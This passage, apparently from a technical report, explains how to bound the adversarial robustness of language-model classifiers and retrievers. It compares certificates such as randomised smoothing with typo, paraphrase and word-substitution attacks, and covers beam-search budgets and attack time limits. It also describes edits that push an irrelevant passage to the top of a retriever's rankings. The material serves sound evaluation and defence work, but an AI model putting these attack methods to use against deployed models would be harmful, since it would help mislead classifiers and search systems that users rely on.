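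| Dataset | One edit: range | One edit: exact value | Two edits: range | Width for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38.80% to 62.20% | 62.07% | 13.93% to 46.47% | 32.5 points |
| SST-2 | 19.00% to 45.26% | 45.22% | 1.83% to 26.11% | 24.3 points |
| IMDB | 47.30% to 61.17% | 61.00% | 6.80% to 52.20% | 45.4 points |
| Fake news | 91.33% to 92.00% | 92.00% | 75.33% to 79.33% | 4.0 points |

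For one edit, the exact value is almost at the upper end of the range, so weak certificates cause nearly all of the uncertainty. The narrow range for fake news comes from only 50 articles, and they are very long, so a single character matters less.

The choice of certificate can greatly change the gap between the lower and upper bounds. With one edit on IMDB, interval bounds certified 47.30% of the reviews, while the limit per edit certified 28.73%. An evaluator can also merge certificates, as with attacks, by counting every example that at least one of them proves robust. The merged lower bound is at least as high as the best individual bound.

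The width of the interval also depends on how the classifier was trained. Jia and colleagues' interval for synonyms on IMDB was less than a percentage point wide partly because they had trained their classifier to raise its certified accuracy.

For larger models, the interval is narrow only for very few edits. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, applied the *CERT-ED* certificate to a smoothed RoBERTa model on AG News. They did not attack the model, but standard accuracy, here about 92%, is always an upper bound on robust accuracy.

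| Word edits allowed | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 92.0% | 7.3 points |
| 2 | 75.2% | 92.0% | 16.8 points |
| 3 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 31.7 points |
| 4 | 38.2% | 92.0% | 53.8 points |
| 5 | 14.5% | 92.0% | 77.5 points |

The paper describes the allowed changes inconsistently, as edits of any kind in one place and as insertions only in another.

An attack could lower the upper bound, but attacking a smoothed classifier takes a lot of computation because each query requires a vote over many copies of the text. With 1,000 copies per vote, the restricted beam search of Jones and colleagues would need up to 1.23 million runs of the model for a text of 50 five-letter words, compared with 5,000 for the label and certificate together. Huang, Marchant and colleagues reduced the vote to 100 copies when they attacked their smoothed models. They did not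 limit the number of edits to match their certified radii, so their attack and certified accuracies do not bracket the same value.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also reduced the computation the certificate needs. They first run the full certificate on a few hundred texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. A new text then needs one run to check the threshold, plus 50 for the label. But the guarantee holds only on average: at most 5% of future texts may pass the check even though an attacker has changed their prediction. On AG News, 66.3% of the texts were classified correctly and passed the check for one edit, and 43.6% did for two. These shares are not lower bounds on robust accuracy in the usual sense, because passing the check does not prove that the prediction for an individual text is robust.

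Smoothing can also extend to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that masks random words, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes a vote over the results. It is unclear how wide the interval would be for such a model. Measuring it would require attacking the same voting system under the same allowed changes.

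## What does a failed search show, and how should results be compared?

Attack accuracy counts a text as correct even if the search missed an error, so it depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched as well as on the classifier. This limits what a comparison of two classifiers under attack can show.

### Which rankings the bounds can prove

Suppose an evaluator has a certified accuracy for classifier A and an attack accuracy for classifier B, on the same examples and attack surface. If A's figure is higher, then

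$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}}(A) \;>\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(B) \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(B)$$

A is therefore more robust than B, by at least the difference between the two figures. The same is true if A's figure is its exact robust accuracy. Most other pairs of figures don't establish which classifier is more robust, as these invented examples show.

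| Figure for A | Figure for B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| exact, 70% | attack, 40% | A leads by at least 30 points |
| certified, 50% | attack, 40% | A leads by at least 10 points |
| attack, 70% | attack, 40% | no ranking |
| certified, 50% | certified, 30% | no ranking |
| exact, 70% | certified, 30% | no ranking |

In the third row, A's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, and B's from 0% to 40%. In the last two rows, B may be the more robust classifier but have a looser certificate.

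Jones and colleagues found that encoded BERT's robust accuracy was at least 36 points higher than the typo corrector's. This comparison is valid because encoded BERT's figure is exact and the corrector's, which comes from an attack, is an upper bound. Under attack, the corrector averaged 35.3% and data augmentation averaged 12.2%. This doesn't prove that the corrector is more robust, because both figures are upper bounds.

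A weak attack makes a defence look more robust. This favours researchers when they test their own defence, but shrinks their apparent lead when they test a rival's. Readers should therefore be most careful when researchers support a new defence only with their own attacks on it.

The two attack surfaces can differ, as long as A's certificate covers every change that the attack on B could make. Suppose A has a certified accuracy of 60% against up to two word edits, and an attack limited to one edit lowers B's accuracy to 50%. A is then more robust than B to one edit and also to two, since allowing a second edit cannot raise B's robust accuracy. If the attack on B had used five edits, the figures would not show which model is more robust to two, because B might withstand two edits and fail only at five.

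Two classifiers' accuracies under attack are not necessarily comparable, even when the attack and its settings are the same, because the attack may miss many more errors on one classifier than on the other. HotFlip ranked some classifiers in the wrong order for this reason.

Attack accuracies allow a fair comparison of two attacks on one classifier if the texts and the attack surface are the same. The lower accuracy is the tighter bound. A single attack can also refute a claimed robust accuracy. For example, if a developer claims 60% and an attack lowers the classifier's accuracy to 40%, the claim is false.

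### What a failure says about one text

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) points out that a failed attack shows only that none of the candidates it tried caused an error.

In one study, researchers measured how much the number of candidate paraphrases affects the success of attacks on FinBERT, a version of BERT that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. For each of 185 sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly, they generated up to 40 paraphrases, kept those that a second language model rated as close in meaning, and tested random subsets of them. With four candidates per sentence, the attack succeeded on about 11% of the sentences. With 25 it succeeded on about 31%, and with all of them (a median of 35) on about 39%. Accuracy under attack therefore fell from 89% to 61%, although the classifier and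 the rule for valid paraphrases stayed the same.

Failed searches would be stronger evidence of robustness if the candidates densely covered everything the attacker could do. In a simplified model where a paraphrase can vary continuously in several directions, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find that the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. Their real paraphrases were far too sparse. Along the direction most harmful to FinBERT, the largest gap between neighbouring candidates typically covered about 83% of the allowed range.

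A large test set does not solve this problem. If an attack fails on all of $n$ randomly chosen texts, then with 95% confidence it would succeed on at most about $3/n$ of all such texts, or 0.3% when $n$ is 1,000. This limit applies only to that attack, and a different one could still succeed on every text.

How much a failure should reassure an evaluator depends on the attack's miss rate, $m$. If $p$ is the share of correctly classified texts that have a harmful perturbation, the chance that a text is robust after the attack has failed on it is

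$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + pm}$$

If half of the texts have a harmful perturbation and the attack misses 10% of those texts, a text that survives the attack has a 91% chance of being robust. If the attack misses 90%, the chance is only 53%, compared with 50% before the attack. Evaluators rarely know the miss rate, because measuring it requires knowing the exact robust accuracy.

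### When the clock stops an attack

An attack can also fail because it runs out of time. In the *CERT-ED* study of randomised smoothing, Huang, Marchant and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and counted an attack as failed if it found no error within ten minutes. They compared their deletion method with RanMASK, an earlier method that masks random words.

One of the attacks was Clare, which can insert words as well as replace them. On SatNews, the dataset with the longest texts, every Clare attack on the two smoothed classifiers timed out, so their accuracy under attack was the same as on unaltered text, 93.2% for deletion and 91.2% for masking. Clare lowered the unsmoothed classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.5%. The smoothed classifiers' unchanged accuracy shows only that Clare needed more than ten minutes, not that smoothing had stopped it completely. BERT-Attack, which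 replaces words, lowered the accuracy of the same smoothed classifiers to 83.3% and 74.5%.

The bound is still valid, because stopping the search early can only raise it. But the time limit favors slower classifiers. In ten minutes, an attack can make 600,000 queries to a classifier that handles 1,000 texts per second, but only 6,000 to a smoothed version that votes over 100 copies of each text.

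For example, a classifier could be made to wait one second before each answer. Its predictions would not change, so neither would its robust accuracy. But an attack with a ten-minute limit could then make at most 600 queries, less than half of what the restricted beam search may need for a text of fifty five-letter words. Accuracy under attack can therefore rise without any gain in robustness.

Time limits may also have affected the ranking of the two smoothing methods on AG News. Under Clare, masking had an accuracy of 77.3% and deletion 67.9%, but deletion was ahead by 7.6 to 9.3 points under the three attacks that replace words or alter characters. Deletion is about three times faster, and Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to it but 4,253 to masking. Huang, Marchant and colleagues attribute the Clare result to this difference in queries. That is plausible, but a test would need to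 allow Clare the same number of queries against both classifiers.

Clare also had a limit of 10,000 queries, which it probably reached often on the faster classifier. Which limit applies depends on the classifier's speed. Suppose an attack stops after 3,000 queries or two hours, whichever comes first. A classifier that answers each query within 2.4 seconds receives all 3,000, while one that takes ten seconds receives only 720.

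An evaluator can show how much the time limit matters by reporting timeouts separately. Suppose that of 1,000 texts, the classifier gets 50 wrong from the start, and the attack breaks 300, finishes without success on 450, and times out on 200. The attack accuracy is 65%. Without the time limit, the same search would have given a figure between 45% and 65%, depending on how many of the 200 it broke. Leaving out the 200 would give 450 out of 800, or 56%, which is not a valid upper bound because all 200 may be robust.

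Attacks on smoothed classifiers can also succeed by chance, because the classifiers' votes are random and the attacks used only 100 copies per vote instead of the usual 1,000. If there are two labels and 52% of all possible copies of a text favour the correct one, a vote over 100 copies gives the wrong label about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for 1,000 copies. An attack that tries thousands of texts is likely to find some that are mislabelled this way. The evaluator should repeat the vote with 1,000 copies before counting a success.

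### What a larger search found

Even an attack that always completes its search can give a misleading figure if the search is small. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured this for retrievers, which find the passages most relevant to a query. For each query, they took three irrelevant passages and tried to edit each one until it ranked first among 8.8 million passages. The edits were simple, such as inserting a character or deleting a word.

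Two retrievers were each attacked with a smaller and a larger beam search. One had ordinary training, and the other had also been trained on edits like those used in the attack.

| | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width | 8 | 16 |
| New versions of each text per step | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum number of steps | 128 | 512 |
| Maximum number of versions scored | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Success rate, ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
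| Success rate, trained on such edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The retriever trained on edits resisted more than nine in ten attacks under the smaller search, but little more than two in ten under the larger one. An evaluator who had run only the smaller search would have greatly overestimated how much the training protected the retriever.

The training still made the attack harder. Counting failures as 512 steps, the larger search took an average of 263 steps against the retriever trained on edits and 63 against the ordinary one. Tamber and colleagues therefore report step counts alongside the success rate. A step count measures the effort that one kind of search needs, so it also cannot prove that one retriever is more robust than another.

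The larger search had a wider beam, more versions of each text and more steps, so the results don't show which of these mattered most. More steps also mean more edits. The smaller search gives a looser bound if the attack surface allows any number of edits, but if it allows only 128, the larger search may have gone outside the attack surface.

Hundreds of edits are acceptable in this test because an irrelevant passage remains irrelevant when it becomes gibberish. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 407 edits, which made much of it unreadable. A film review with that many typos might no longer have a clear label, so evaluators of text classifiers need to check that the labels still apply before copying these settings.

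A search this large is practical for a modest test set. The most demanding one took about 24 hours on a single H100 (a powerful graphics processor) to attack 300 responses scored by a model with three billion parameters, or about five minutes per response.

### What to report

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari argue that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it. Si and Zhang followed a similar rule in their study of programming-by-example systems, publishing the number of candidates for each test so that readers would not mistake "no attack found" for a claim about every possible string. The distinction mattered in one set of public tasks, where their search found no successful attack with two changes but found some with three.

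Comparing search results requires knowing how each search selected from its candidates, as well as the number of candidates. On eight tasks chosen by Si and Zhang for being fragile, a search for the most harmful single change succeeded every time, while random changes from the same pool succeeded 11% of the time.

A report on a beam-search attack should therefore include:

- the attack surface, with any perturbation budget, defined separately from what the search tried;
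- the rule for choosing candidates and the number per word, including unusual cases such as the five-letter words that the typo study left out;
- the beam width, and whether the program removes duplicates;
- the order in which the search visits the words, or a statement that it considers every position at each step;
- the average and maximum number of queries, with failed attacks included, and the number of model runs that one query takes;
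- every stopping rule, and the number of texts on which each one ended the attack;
- the number of random seeds, and whether the evaluator merged the runs, averaged them or picked one;
- the attack accuracy at several budgets, up to the largest the evaluator could afford.

The reported robust accuracy can depend on how runs with different random seeds are combined. If two runs on a deterministic classifier give 42% and 40%, their average of 41% is a valid upper bound, but counting a text as an error if either run caused one gives 40% or less. Publishing the result for each text, along with the altered texts that caused errors, lets other researchers check the successful attacks and add their own.

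### Why a flat curve is not proof

Measuring accuracy under attack at several search budgets gives a curve. The curve can't rise with budget if each larger budget continues the same search, or if the evaluator merges the results of all runs so far. It can rise if the runs are separate, because a wider beam sometimes misses an error that a narrower one finds.

A curve that is still falling shows that the bound is too high. FinBERT's was still falling when the paraphrases ran out. A curve that has levelled off is more reassuring, but it may mean only that the search has found all the easy errors.

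Suppose a classifier labels every text correctly as written. Of these texts, 60% are robust, 20% have common errors that each random query finds with a chance of 1%, and 20% have rare errors that each query finds with a chance of one in a million. The expected accuracy under attack is then:

| Queries per text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87.3% |
| 500 | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% |
| 10,000 | 79.8% |
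| 100,000 | 78.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 67.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 60.0% |

Increasing the number of queries from 500 to 10,000 lowers the upper bound by only 0.3 points. The bound is still almost 20 points above the robust accuracy of 60%, even though the curve looks flat.

The accuracy found by a beam search can also level off permanently above the true value if the candidate set leaves out the necessary typos. A plateau is better evidence when searches with different candidates, scores and word orders all level off at about the same accuracy, because they are less likely to miss the same attacks.
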